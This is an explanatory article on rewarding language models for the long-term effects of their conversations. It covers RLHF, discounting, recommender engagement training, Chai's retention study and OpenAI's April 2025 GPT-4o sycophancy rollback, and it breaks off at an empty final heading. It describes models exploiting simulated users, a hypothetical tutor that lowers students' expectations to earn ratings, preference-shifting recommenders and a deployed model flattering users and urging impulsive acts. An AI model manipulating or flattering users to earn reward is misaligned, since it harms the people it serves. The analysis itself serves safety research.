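# Training AI models on the long-term consequences of their interactions with people

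## What training on long-term consequences means

Training on long-term consequences is a kind of reinforcement learning in which developers reward a language model for the effects of its conversations over many messages or months of use. Usually, people instead rate single replies, and training makes highly rated replies more common. The two approaches give different results when a reply pleases someone now but harms them later.

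For example, a student asks an assistant for the answer to a hard algebra homework problem every evening and copies out the correct, clearly written solution. The student would probably give these replies full marks, and so would most hired raters. A month later, the student sits an exam without the assistant, having practised almost no algebra.

Hamsa Bastani of the Wharton School and five co-authors ran an experiment close to this with high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with ChatGPT and some without, and then everyone took a test unaided. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, the students with ChatGPT solved 48% more of the practice problems but scored 17% worse on the test. A third group, using a version that gave hints and withheld the answer, solved 127% more practice problems than the students working alone but did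 no better on the test. Anyone choosing between these assistants on practice results alone would not have seen that students who used plain ChatGPT did worse on the test. Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that she worries about people who lean on such tools as a "crutch" and never build the skills they need to use them well.

Other experiments found that AI can help students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, then tested them without it immediately and a week later. Access to AI raised scores, and a smaller gain remained after a week. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a randomised physics study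 in which a carefully designed AI tutor beat active-learning classes on immediate learning gains, and concludes that the evidence supports no universal claim in either direction. That seems right, and it makes the training problem harder, because a developer can't just write a rule against AI help, as they could if it always hurt. The results suggest that the effect depends on how the assistant helps and what the student does with the help, and a rating given when the reply arrives captures little of that.

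### From a rated reply to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. It picks actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to every possible action in each situation. Training has the agent act many times and adjusts the policy to make actions more likely when they led to more reward than expected. Nobody has to show the agent the right action, but training reinforces whatever behavior is rewarded, whether or not the developers intended it.

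For a chat assistant the policy is the language model itself. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives a convenient notation. The user opens with a message $o_0$, the model replies with $y_1$, the user answers with $o_1$, and so on. Before its reply number $t$ the model has the history

$$x_t = (o_0, y_1, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$$

and it draws the reply from its policy, $y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. One message and its reply make a turn. One continuous conversation, however many turns it has, is a session. The user's answer $o_t$ then becomes part of $x_{t+1}$, so each reply helps to produce the situation in which the model must act next.

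Tuning on ratings of single replies, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, leaves that last fact out. In its common form it has three steps. Developers take a stock of conversation histories, have the model write two replies to each, and ask people which reply is better. They then train a second model, a reward model, to give each reply a score $r(x,y)$, fitted so that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is $\sigma(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Finally they adjust the assistant to raise its average score,

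$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

$D$ is the fixed set of conversation histories. The reply $y$ may come twenty turns into a conversation, but the calculation stops there, so it includes neither what the user would have written next nor the exam. The method can still be useful. The blog post *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?* credits models of human preference with making assistants more helpful, and credits a later technique, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, with improving their reasoning. The later technique doesn't help the student either, because a checker would pass the copied solution.

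To train on consequences, developers replace the score of one reply with a sum over what follows:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

The expectation averages over the user's answers as well as the model's replies, and $T$ sets the horizon, which is how far into the future training counts rewards. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less. With a horizon of one turn, this reduces to single-reply tuning. A longer horizon can include the rest of the session, or the exam a month away, if somebody can measure the result and use it in training.

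A good rater already thinks ahead. A teacher comparing a full solution with a well-chosen hint might prefer the hint because it prepares the student better for the exam. If ratings equalled the total future benefit of each reply, picking the best-rated reply would capture most of that benefit, and developers would have much less need to train over long horizons. But the rater would have to know whether this student will work through the hint or give up and open another chatbot. Contractor and Reyes needed a week and a second test to tell lasting gains from fading ones.

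### Long tasks, long conversations, long relationships

Researchers use "long-horizon" for at least three different things, and papers on one often turn up in searches for another.

In recent work, the phrase most often refers to training a model on long tasks that it carries out with tools. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained a model to complete users' requests by operating apps inside AppWorld, a simulated set of digital services. Their 32-billion-parameter agent beat OpenAI's much larger o1 by 9 percentage points, and it learned to consult documentation and recover from setbacks. The research agents in *Long-MDR* (2026) work through more than 75 rounds of tool use on a single question. They are hard to train because early policies waste compute on long attempts, and later the policy can settle into a narrow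 range of behaviour while it is still improving, so the researchers lengthened the attempts in stages. In such work, the user only supplies a request and collects a result. The model's other interactions are with software, such as documentation that stays the same however often the model reads it.

A long conversation is a different problem because a person answers at every step. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) covers mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical recommendation, where the assistant has to find out what the person needs, partly by asking. It treats the turn as the natural unit of planning and argues that the value of an unfinished conversation is so hard to predict partly because users vary.

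An assistant's success rate can depend heavily on how the user behaves. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) used GPT-4o as the assistant in coding and mathematics conversations and changed only the model that played the user. The assistant succeeded 74.6% of the time when the user was another copy of GPT-4o, which was unusually cooperative and wrote simple, direct requests. Success fell to 57.4% when the user was a model trained to write as users do.

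A long relationship spans many sessions over weeks or months, and most of the person's life happens between them. The student goes to class, sits the exam and perhaps drops the subject, but none of this appears in the chat log unless the student mentions it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* takes a step towards this setting by proposing to learn continually from users' messages and adapt to each user in the process. But its signal still comes from inside the conversation, and a student who contentedly copies answers for a month may never write a message that reveals the harm.

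How an assistant affects people over time is a question about long conversations and long relationships. Methods for training on long tool-use tasks can carry over, particularly those for extending training across many steps, but their rewards cannot, because completing a task is weak evidence of how the assistant affected the person who asked for it.

### Why the user counts as an agent

In principle, a developer could treat the user as part of the model's environment. The user's answers would have certain probabilities, like the results of a web search, and the model would learn which of its replies tend to go well. This may be good enough for a short exchange with strangers.

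It works less well over months, because people have goals of their own and change how they pursue them once they learn what the assistant will do. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics course. They compared word problems, which students can easily give to a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to give to one. After ChatGPT's release, college students' learning time on the word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter, reaching 26.9% over eleven quarters. It fell by 31.3% for high-school students and 9.0% for middle-school students, with no detectable change for pupils in Grade 5. FutureEd notes that the study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed. The decline may have been gradual because students worked out month by month what they no longer had to do themselves, or because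 each student switched at once but more students switched over time. Quarterly totals can't easily separate the two. In either case, a tutor trained on records from the first of those quarters would have met students who behaved differently by the eleventh.

Many researchers describe the problem as multi-agent because the person is a second agent with their own policy. Training changes the assistant's behaviour, people adjust to the change, and the next round of data reflects their adjustments. Groups add a further difficulty because a reply that suits one member of a project team may work against a colleague, in which case the assistant has no single user goal to serve.

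The multi-agent view also suggests training models by having them practise on each other. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model plays every participant in a conversation and is rewarded according to how the conversation ends. This practice is cheap, but the blog post *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* warns that a model trained with partners that are not human-like learns to cooperate with other models in narrow ways, and then does badly with people. It adds that with enough reinforcement learning, the model will find any unrealistic weakness in the simulated user, such as a phrasing that makes the simulator agree when a person would refuse. The results in *Flipping the Dialogue* lend this concern some support, because the easy partner inflated the assistant's score even though the assistant had not trained against it.

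### How the field got here

The problem is older than chatbots. For recommender systems, which choose the next video or article for a person, the item that person is most likely to click next may not be the one that keeps them satisfied. By the late 2010s, large platforms were training some of these systems on behaviour over longer periods. Dialogue researchers had started earlier, using reinforcement learning from the late 1990s to train telephone systems that booked flights or found restaurants, often with simulated callers because real ones were scarce. The reward typically added points for a completed booking and subtracted a small amount for each turn. These systems chose from a short list of moves, such as "ask for the date", whereas a language model can write anything. *One Model, All Roles* says older algorithms do not transfer easily because the number of possible states and actions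 is enormous.

Language models also provided a passable imitation of a person to practise with, which earlier work had lacked. Papers on simulated users, turn-by-turn rewards and multi-party practice followed in 2025 and 2026. Companies also took an interest, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that the start-up humans& would use reinforcement learning to train models that ask workers for the information they need. Futurism's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood* quotes humans& co-founder Andi Peng, who contrasted that aim with her former employer Anthropic's pride in models that work for "50 hours by itself". These reports describe plans rather than results, and most of the published experiments still stop at the end of a conversation.

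### The decisions a training team has to make

A team that wants to train an assistant this way has to make the following choices, roughly in this order, because each limits the ones after it.

1. How far the horizon reaches, and what the model may know about the person when it replies. A horizon of one session needs only the conversation so far. A horizon of months needs some record of earlier sessions.
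2. Which outcome earns the reward. For the student it could be a thumbs-up, another visit tomorrow, or the exam mark, and these would train three different tutors.
3. Who plays the user during training. Real students are slow to produce exam results, and experiments on them can do harm. Simulated students are fast and may be wrong in ways that training will exploit.
4. How to divide a late reward among the many replies that came before it. A good mark in June says very little about one hint in May.
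5. Whether the people and other AI systems in training stay fixed or learn as well, and whose goals count when several of them share a conversation.
6. Which ways of earning the reward to rule out. A tutor can raise students' satisfaction by teaching them better or by persuading them to expect less, and the reward may be the same for both.
7. How to test the result on real people, over a period at least as long as the horizon, with a measure that played no part in training.

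## Stating the problem: why later effects change the best reply

If a reply had no effect on a student beyond the rating it earned, a developer could treat every request for help as a separate problem. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. The learner sees some information (the context), picks an action and gets a reward immediately, and its choice doesn't affect the contexts it sees later. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treated choosing news stories at Yahoo as a contextual bandit. The context described the reader and the articles, the action was to show one of the articles, and the reward was a click. The paper's method got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the context.

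Single-reply tuning has the same structure. The context is the conversation so far, the action is the whole reply, and the reward is the reward model's score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this formulation has no states or transition function, the parts of a learning problem that describe how an action changes what comes next. The survey describes this as the formulation's main appeal, because the learner never has to explore how the world responds. But the formulation leaves out how the assistant's replies affect the conversations it later has to respond to.

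### Adding consequences

A Markov decision process models how each action affects later states. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s_t, a_t)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that still matters.

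Researchers usually treat the transcript of a conversation as the state and the model's reply as the action, as in *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024). The transition is the arrival of the user's next message, which is random because the user could write many things. The reward may arrive late. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a customer conversation whose outcome, such as a purchase or a resolved complaint, becomes known only after the customer's next message.

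The designer of the training problem also chooses how long a step is. *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of practice tasks for language models, treats each token (a word or part of one) as an action. For the student with the nightly algebra homework, a whole session is a more natural step. The state is what the student can do, the action is giving answers or hints, the transition is how the session changes the student's ability, and the reward is that evening's rating.

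The learner tries to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards from now on with later ones scaled down:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0$, only the present reward counts, and the learner behaves as it would in a bandit problem. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward twenty sessions away counts about 36% as much as the same reward today. A reward of $r$ in every session has a discounted total of $r/(1-\gamma)$, or $20r$ at 0.95, so people often describe that discount factor as giving a horizon of roughly twenty steps.

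### Answers or hints

Suppose giving the answer earns a rating of 0.9 every session. Giving hints earns 0.6 for three sessions, while the student struggles, and 1.0 in every session after that, because the student can now do the work. A single-reply learner compares 0.9 with 0.6 and gives the answer. It would give hints to a student who had already had three sessions of them, because 1.0 is higher than 0.9, but it never gives a student those first three sessions of hints.

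The returns of the two policies are

$$G_{\text{answers}} = \frac{0.9}{1-\gamma}, \qquad G_{\text{hints}} = 0.6(1+\gamma+\gamma^2) + \frac{\gamma^3}{1-\gamma} = \frac{0.6 + 0.4\gamma^3}{1-\gamma}.$$

Hints give a higher return than answers when $0.6 + 0.4\gamma^3 > 0.9$. That requires $\gamma^3 > 0.75$, or a discount factor $\gamma$ above about 0.909. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the return is 18.0 for answers and about 18.86 for hints.

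Hints win by a small margin, and at a discount factor of 0.95 their running total passes that of answers only in the seventeenth session. If training counted only the first ten sessions' rewards, answers would win at any discount factor, because even with no discounting they would earn 9.0 and hints 8.8.

The effect of the discount factor also depends on whether a step is a turn or a session. If a developer sets $\gamma = 0.95$ per turn and sessions last ten turns, the discount factor per session is about 0.60, and the learner goes back to giving answers. A discount factor of 0.95 per session requires about 0.995 per turn.

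The hints policy is better only because three evenings of help change what the student can do on the fourth. In some tasks with many turns, early choices don't have this kind of lasting effect. In *COBALT* (2026), a model writes a program, sees a test that the program fails and tries again. A bad first attempt doesn't prevent a perfect second one, a property called one-step recoverability, so *COBALT* treats the task as a contextual bandit and trains the model to make the best choice at each turn. A tutor can likewise fix a confusing sentence in its next reply, but it can't make up for a month of copied homework on the night before the exam.

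### What the transcript leaves out

The hints example assumed that the tutor could see what the student knows, but a real assistant sees only messages. The usual model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the state $s_t$ is hidden and the assistant receives an observation $o_t$ that depends on it. The hidden state includes the student's grasp of algebra, their patience, their opinion of the assistant and what happened at school that day. The observation is what they type. Actions and rewards are as before, but the transition now changes the person as well as the transcript. The assistant has to choose its replies based on a guess about that person.

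*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a small example to show why the visible record is not enough to tell users apart. Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. A recommender that records only clicks treats them as being in the same state, yet Alice is more likely to read the next article, which is about federal politics. Two students who paste in the same homework question could differ too, since one may want to check finished work and the other may not have started.

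*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's actions into text and structured actions such as tool calls, and treats only structured actions as able to change the state of the environment. This simplification is reasonable when the environment is a file system or a website, but it fails when the environment is a person, because text is how an assistant changes what the person believes and does.

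### When the other side has goals too

A partially observable process still treats the student as part of the environment, whereas a Markov game treats each participant as an agent. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a Markov game as one in which the agents share a state, each has its own set of actions and its own reward function, and the next state depends on what all of them do.

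In the homework case, the state is again the transcript and the student's situation. The assistant's actions are its replies. The student's actions include what to type, whether to attempt the exercise first and whether to open a different chatbot. The student's reward might be finishing the homework with little effort, and the assistant's might be the student's rating. The transition depends on both the assistant's and the student's actions, because the student learns algebra from a hint only by working through it.

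When people adjust to an assistant, they can change the transition function it faces. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that any one agent's transition function depends on the other agents' policies, which often change. For example, three sessions of hints may produce a capable student this term but not next term, when students have found a way to get answers elsewhere.

### The same rewards from a worse tutor

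Suppose a different tutor spends three sessions telling the student that nobody does algebra by hand any more, that the exam is unfair and that sensible people check everything with an assistant. The student finds this irritating and rates the sessions 0.6. By the fourth session, the student has stopped expecting to understand the work and rates each copied answer 1.0.

The rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, then 1.0 forever, the same as for the tutor that gave hints. At a discount factor of 0.95, both tutors have a return of about 18.86, and both beat the tutor that hands over answers. Training on the return alone therefore does not favor teaching. Lengthening the horizon made both tutors more attractive.

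The two tutors affected the student's hidden state differently, but the reward doesn't measure that state. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) criticize engagement measures for the same reason in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

Measuring the hidden state would help a developer, who would then know that one student can do algebra and the other has given up. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that better information doesn't settle the whole question. In their example, Bob values a conspiracy theory at −100, but seeing one turns him into a believer who values the next at +100. If each item counts at the value Bob gives it at the time, the best policy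 for any horizon longer than two steps is to show him a conspiracy theory at every step. Most people would call that manipulation. Yet the same numbers can also describe a change that seems good for the person, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right policy. Somebody still has to decide whether to use Bob's judgement from before his preferences changed or after.

### Changing the user as a means to reward

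The bad tutor is an example of a general problem. An assistant's replies affect what the user believes, wants and can do. These affect the user's later reactions, which determine the reward. If some states of mind reliably produce more reward than others, a policy that moves users into those states will have a higher return than one that leaves users as they are, unless it loses too much reward in the process. Training favours policies with higher returns, so it favours changing the user, whether or not anyone made that a goal.

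Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) make part of this precise in *Agent Incentives*. They draw each problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if it could gain by choosing its effect on that variable separately from its effects on everything else. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the system's decision, through the variable, to its reward. In their example, the posts a recommender shows shift a user's opinions, and those opinions affect clicks, so the path exists.

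The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and it is only as accurate as its arrows. The argument holds even if the model has no intention of controlling anyone. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this kind of incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would benefit from control over a variable, from an intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. A tutor could make students dependent simply because training reinforced the replies that came before high ratings.

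Carroll and Foote's paper adds a result about the horizon for simple models in which the user has two possible states of mind, each action's effect is certain and the user can't change back. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, then every optimal policy changes the user when the horizon is long enough. In the homework example, the averages are 1.0 and 0.9, and with no discounting the horizon must be longer than twelve sessions. The result covers both good and bad changes, because Carroll and Foote define influence as any departure from how the user would have developed without the system, which includes teaching.

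These claims are about the best possible policy, which training doesn't always find. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the reward, *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. The argument above shows only that the incentive is present.

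To learn from later effects, the learner must be able to connect what it said in the first session with a rating in the fourth, and it must also try the behaviour. Suppose an assistant gives answers by default and tries hints in 5% of sessions, independently each time. Three hint sessions in a row then occur about once in 8,000 attempts, and until they do, every hint looks like a mistake. The bad tutor's campaign is just as hard to find by chance. A language model starts out more likely to try both, because its training text includes many examples of teachers and salesmen, but we can't predict from the return alone which it will find first.

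Finally, the model has to be able to influence the reward. If the reward were the student's mark on an algebra exam set and graded by strangers, the model could still raise it by teaching algebra, but not by persuading the student to expect less. The choice of outcome can therefore remove some harmful ways of earning reward and keep a useful one. It can't remove every way that works by influencing the student, because teaching is one of them.

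Even when all these conditions hold, influencing users may not increase a system's reward. Some users' preferences may not shift, and the simulated recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained did not try to polarise a centrist user whose clicks it couldn't increase that way. Influence may also lose more reward later than it gains at first. Clickbait gets a click today but erodes the user's trust, so a recommender that counts only the next click will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and Foote's paper, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A short horizon is therefore an incomplete safeguard, although it does rule out strategies that take several sessions to increase reward.

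The argument seems to give a reason to expect pressure towards influence, but experiments are needed to show how strong that pressure is. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a useful test, which compares the trained policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations couldn't change the user's preferences. If the two policies ever make different choices, the system is exploiting its influence. Nobody can directly produce the second policy with real people, and a simulated comparison is only as reliable as the simulated user.

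### What a longer horizon costs

A developer who accepts all this and still wants the longer horizon will need more data. Sixty evenings of homework with one student provide sixty rated examples for training on single replies. For training on the whole period, they provide only one example, the student's full history, because each session depends on the ones before it.

The long-term return is also a noisier signal than the first rating. Suppose one student's ratings vary from evening to evening with a standard deviation of 0.3, and students' average ratings differ with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first-session gap of 0.3 between answers and hints is then about as large as the noise in a single rating. With a discount factor of 0.95, the gap between returns is 0.86, but this is only about two-fifths of the noise in one student's return, because a generous student's higher ratings add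 up over the evenings. The team therefore needs about six times as many students to tell the two policies apart by their returns as by their first ratings, and has to follow each student for months.

*Regressing the Relative Future* points out that the text of a conversation is trivial to reset. A developer can, for example, feed the model the first six turns again and try a different seventh reply. With a simulated user, this allows many comparisons from the same starting point, but a developer cannot return a real student to an earlier week.

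Delayed outcomes also make training data slower to collect. *COBALT* lists two difficulties with learning from outcomes over many turns. Rewards are sparse, so it is hard to tell which turn deserves the credit, and the standard approach is expensive because it collects fresh attempts after every update to the policy. A fresh attempt takes some computing time in coding, but with the student it takes a term, and the developer may have replaced the tutoring model by the time the exam marks arrive.

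People also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The student may get a better teacher or drop the subject. Krueger and colleagues separate the changes that a learning system causes in the people it serves from the changes that would have happened anyway, and a simple before-and-after comparison mixes the two. A tutor that happened to give hints in the month when the class finally understood algebra would get credit for the improvement. Randomly assigning students to answers or hints for the whole period would solve much of this problem, but it would mean knowingly giving some students what may be the worse tutor.

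These difficulties help explain why developers often train on signals that are available sooner. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, says that long-term outcomes are rarely measured and are hard to turn into frequent training signals. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) uses a quicker substitute in a recommender system. It first defines the ideal objective, a discounted sum of rewards for users returning or staying active within a set time. It then replaces this with a proxy built from two models, one that predicts whether the user will open the recommended item and one that predicts what the user will do next.

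## Rewarding approval and return visits

The easiest signals to collect are the ones a chat product already records: thumbs-up ratings, how long each session lasts, how many messages the user sends, whether they come back the next day and whether they keep paying. Thumbs-up ratings measure approval, and the rest measure engagement, or how much people use the product. A company can use most of these signals in training within days.

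### What each signal records

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply enough to click a button. Users who don't click leave no record. The student with the nightly algebra homework would give a thumbs-up even to a wrong solution that looked right, because the teacher wouldn't have marked it yet.

Session length and message counts go up when users are absorbed or stuck. By these measures, a student who needs nine messages to get a clear explanation looks more engaged than one who needs two. The designers of old telephone booking systems penalised every extra turn, while a company that rewards long sessions does the opposite.

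Whether a person returns the next day is measured after the session ends, so it can help identify replies that pleased people but turned out to be useless. But a student who hasn't learned algebra needs the assistant every evening and may stop coming once they have, so rewarding return visits can favor replies that don't teach. Return visits also depend on the school calendar and on whether a competing product is free.

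Paying takes more thought than clicking, so a renewed subscription is better evidence that somebody values the product. But a renewal comes once a month, after perhaps hundreds of replies, so it is hard to tell which replies influenced it. The person paying may also be the user's parent, or someone who forgot to cancel.

### Recommenders that looked past the click

These problems arose in video recommendation before they arose in chatbots. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) treated part of YouTube's recommender as a Markov decision process. The state was a running summary of what the user had watched, and an action was a choice among millions of videos. A video that the user didn't click got zero reward, and other rewards depended on what the user did. Training added up rewards over the next four to ten hours, so a video also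 got credit for what the user watched after it.

REINFORCE is a standard learning method that makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. It assumes that the current policy chose the actions, but YouTube's logs came from older recommenders. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each example by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the new policy's probability of choosing that video and $\beta$ is an estimate of the older recommenders' probability. Actions that the old systems rarely tried then count for more.

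A simulation with ten items shows the effect. Item 1 gives a reward of 1, item 2 a reward of 2, and so on up to item 10. The old policy shows worse items more often, with item 1 appearing ten times as often as item 10. Without the correction, the new policy learns to choose item $i$ with a probability proportional to $i(11-i)$, so it picks the best and worst items about 4.5% of the time each. With the correction, it learns to pick the best item every time. An AI tutor trained on old chat logs has the same problem if the previous tutor nearly always gave answers, because the logs contain thousands of well-rated answers and very few hints.

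The exact correction also multiplies in the ratios for all later steps, and over a long sequence the product can become huge. Ten steps with a ratio of 1.5 give a weight of about 58, so a few unusual sessions can dominate training. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current step and capped it, which adds some bias but makes learning steadier. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the approach to whole sessions, with a correction that covers several steps.

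In live tests, the basic correction produced no significant change in watch time but raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that users were "getting more enjoyment". A further correction, for pages that show many videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. They counted both results as improvements, although the number of videos moved in opposite directions. Unless both measures had fallen, it's hard to see how they could have shown that users enjoyed YouTube less. The tests also can't show what the longer horizon contributed, because the old and new versions in each test used the same reward.

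Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, tested the horizon more directly. A slate is a set of items that the user sees together. Even 20 items make 1,140 possible slates of three, too many to learn about one by one. Their method, SlateQ, builds the value of a slate from the values of its items:

$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\,\bar{Q}(s,i).$$

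Here $P(i \mid s,A)$ is the probability that a user in state $s$ picks item $i$ from slate $A$, and $\bar{Q}(s,i)$ is the expected total engagement from then on if the user picks it. The system learns $\bar{Q}$ from pairs of consecutive homepage visits. For each video the user clicked, the training target is the engagement with that video plus the estimated value of the next slate, so training doesn't require the user's full history. The discount depends on the time between visits, because users may return within the hour or a week later.

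For three weeks, a small share of YouTube's users got recommendations from this system. The comparison group's recommender had the same network and inputs but predicted only immediate engagement. Users of the long-horizon version had more engagement time per session, and the difference was consistent and statistically significant. This is fairly good evidence that training for later engagement increases it.

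It is less clear whether users got anything better. In Ie and colleagues' simulation, the best long-horizon version produced about 5% more engagement than the short-sighted one and recommended items of much higher quality, because good items lengthened sessions in the simulator. The live test's results included engagement but no comparable measure of quality.

### Chai's chatbots

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make chatbot conversations more engaging, with the stated aim of keeping users coming back. Most of them worked at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

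They started with GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and tuned it on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They then trained a smaller model to score replies, using labels from the app's logs. One version predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. Another predicted whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing the button for a new one. A third predicted both. When a user wrote a message, GPT-J produced four replies and the app showed the highest-scoring one.

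This method uses the scores to select among replies without changing GPT-J, so it is not full reinforcement learning, but it still optimizes for the same target. Irvine and colleagues gave each version to a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared it with GPT-J alone. They defined retention as the share of users active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
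|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on retention. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably real. One explanation is that a cliffhanger keeps people typing in the current conversation, while a reply they wouldn't want to replace is more likely to be a good one. Irvine and colleagues write in their abstract that a gain of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" a gain of more than 30% in retention. That doesn't fit their table well, because the version with the 30% gain in retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

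Star ratings were a weak signal. Users gave the top rating, four stars, 84.3% of the time. Selecting replies for their chance of getting four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while selecting for three or more stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Avoiding bad replies apparently mattered more than finding excellent ones. Engagement also depended on factors unrelated to what the chatbot wrote. For example, adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

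The numbers need some caution because a company is reporting on its own product, and the paper still has drafting notes and blanks where figures should be. But such large comparisons on live users are unusual in this field. A longer conversation may be roughly what someone wants when they open the app to enjoy a story. That is harder to assume of someone who talks to a chatbot "friend" every night, and Irvine and colleagues didn't measure how users were doing after the thirty days.

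### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users even when doing so was inaccurate or against their interests. It endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

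OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A few days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

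OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As an invented example, suppose a flattering reply scores −0.3 on the main signal and +0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a plainer reply scores zero on both. If only the main signal counts, the plainer reply scores higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.6 and thumbs ratings 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.02, even though the main signal still counts for more.

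OpenAI wrote that each of the changes may have contributed to the flattery, though people often say that thumbs-up training caused it. Neither of its explanations describes a model retrained with only the thumbs signal removed.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, though none of the tests it required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to some users and compare them with the rest. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it based on their response.

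OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, so those ratings were likely to improve whether or not the model had become more useful. The testers' doubts were vaguer, but they didn't depend on those ratings.

By the Sunday after the launch, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

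It also promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would help reduce flattery that people soon tire of, but it would not stop a tutor from keeping students satisfied by lowering their expectations.

### Approval of advice that may do harm

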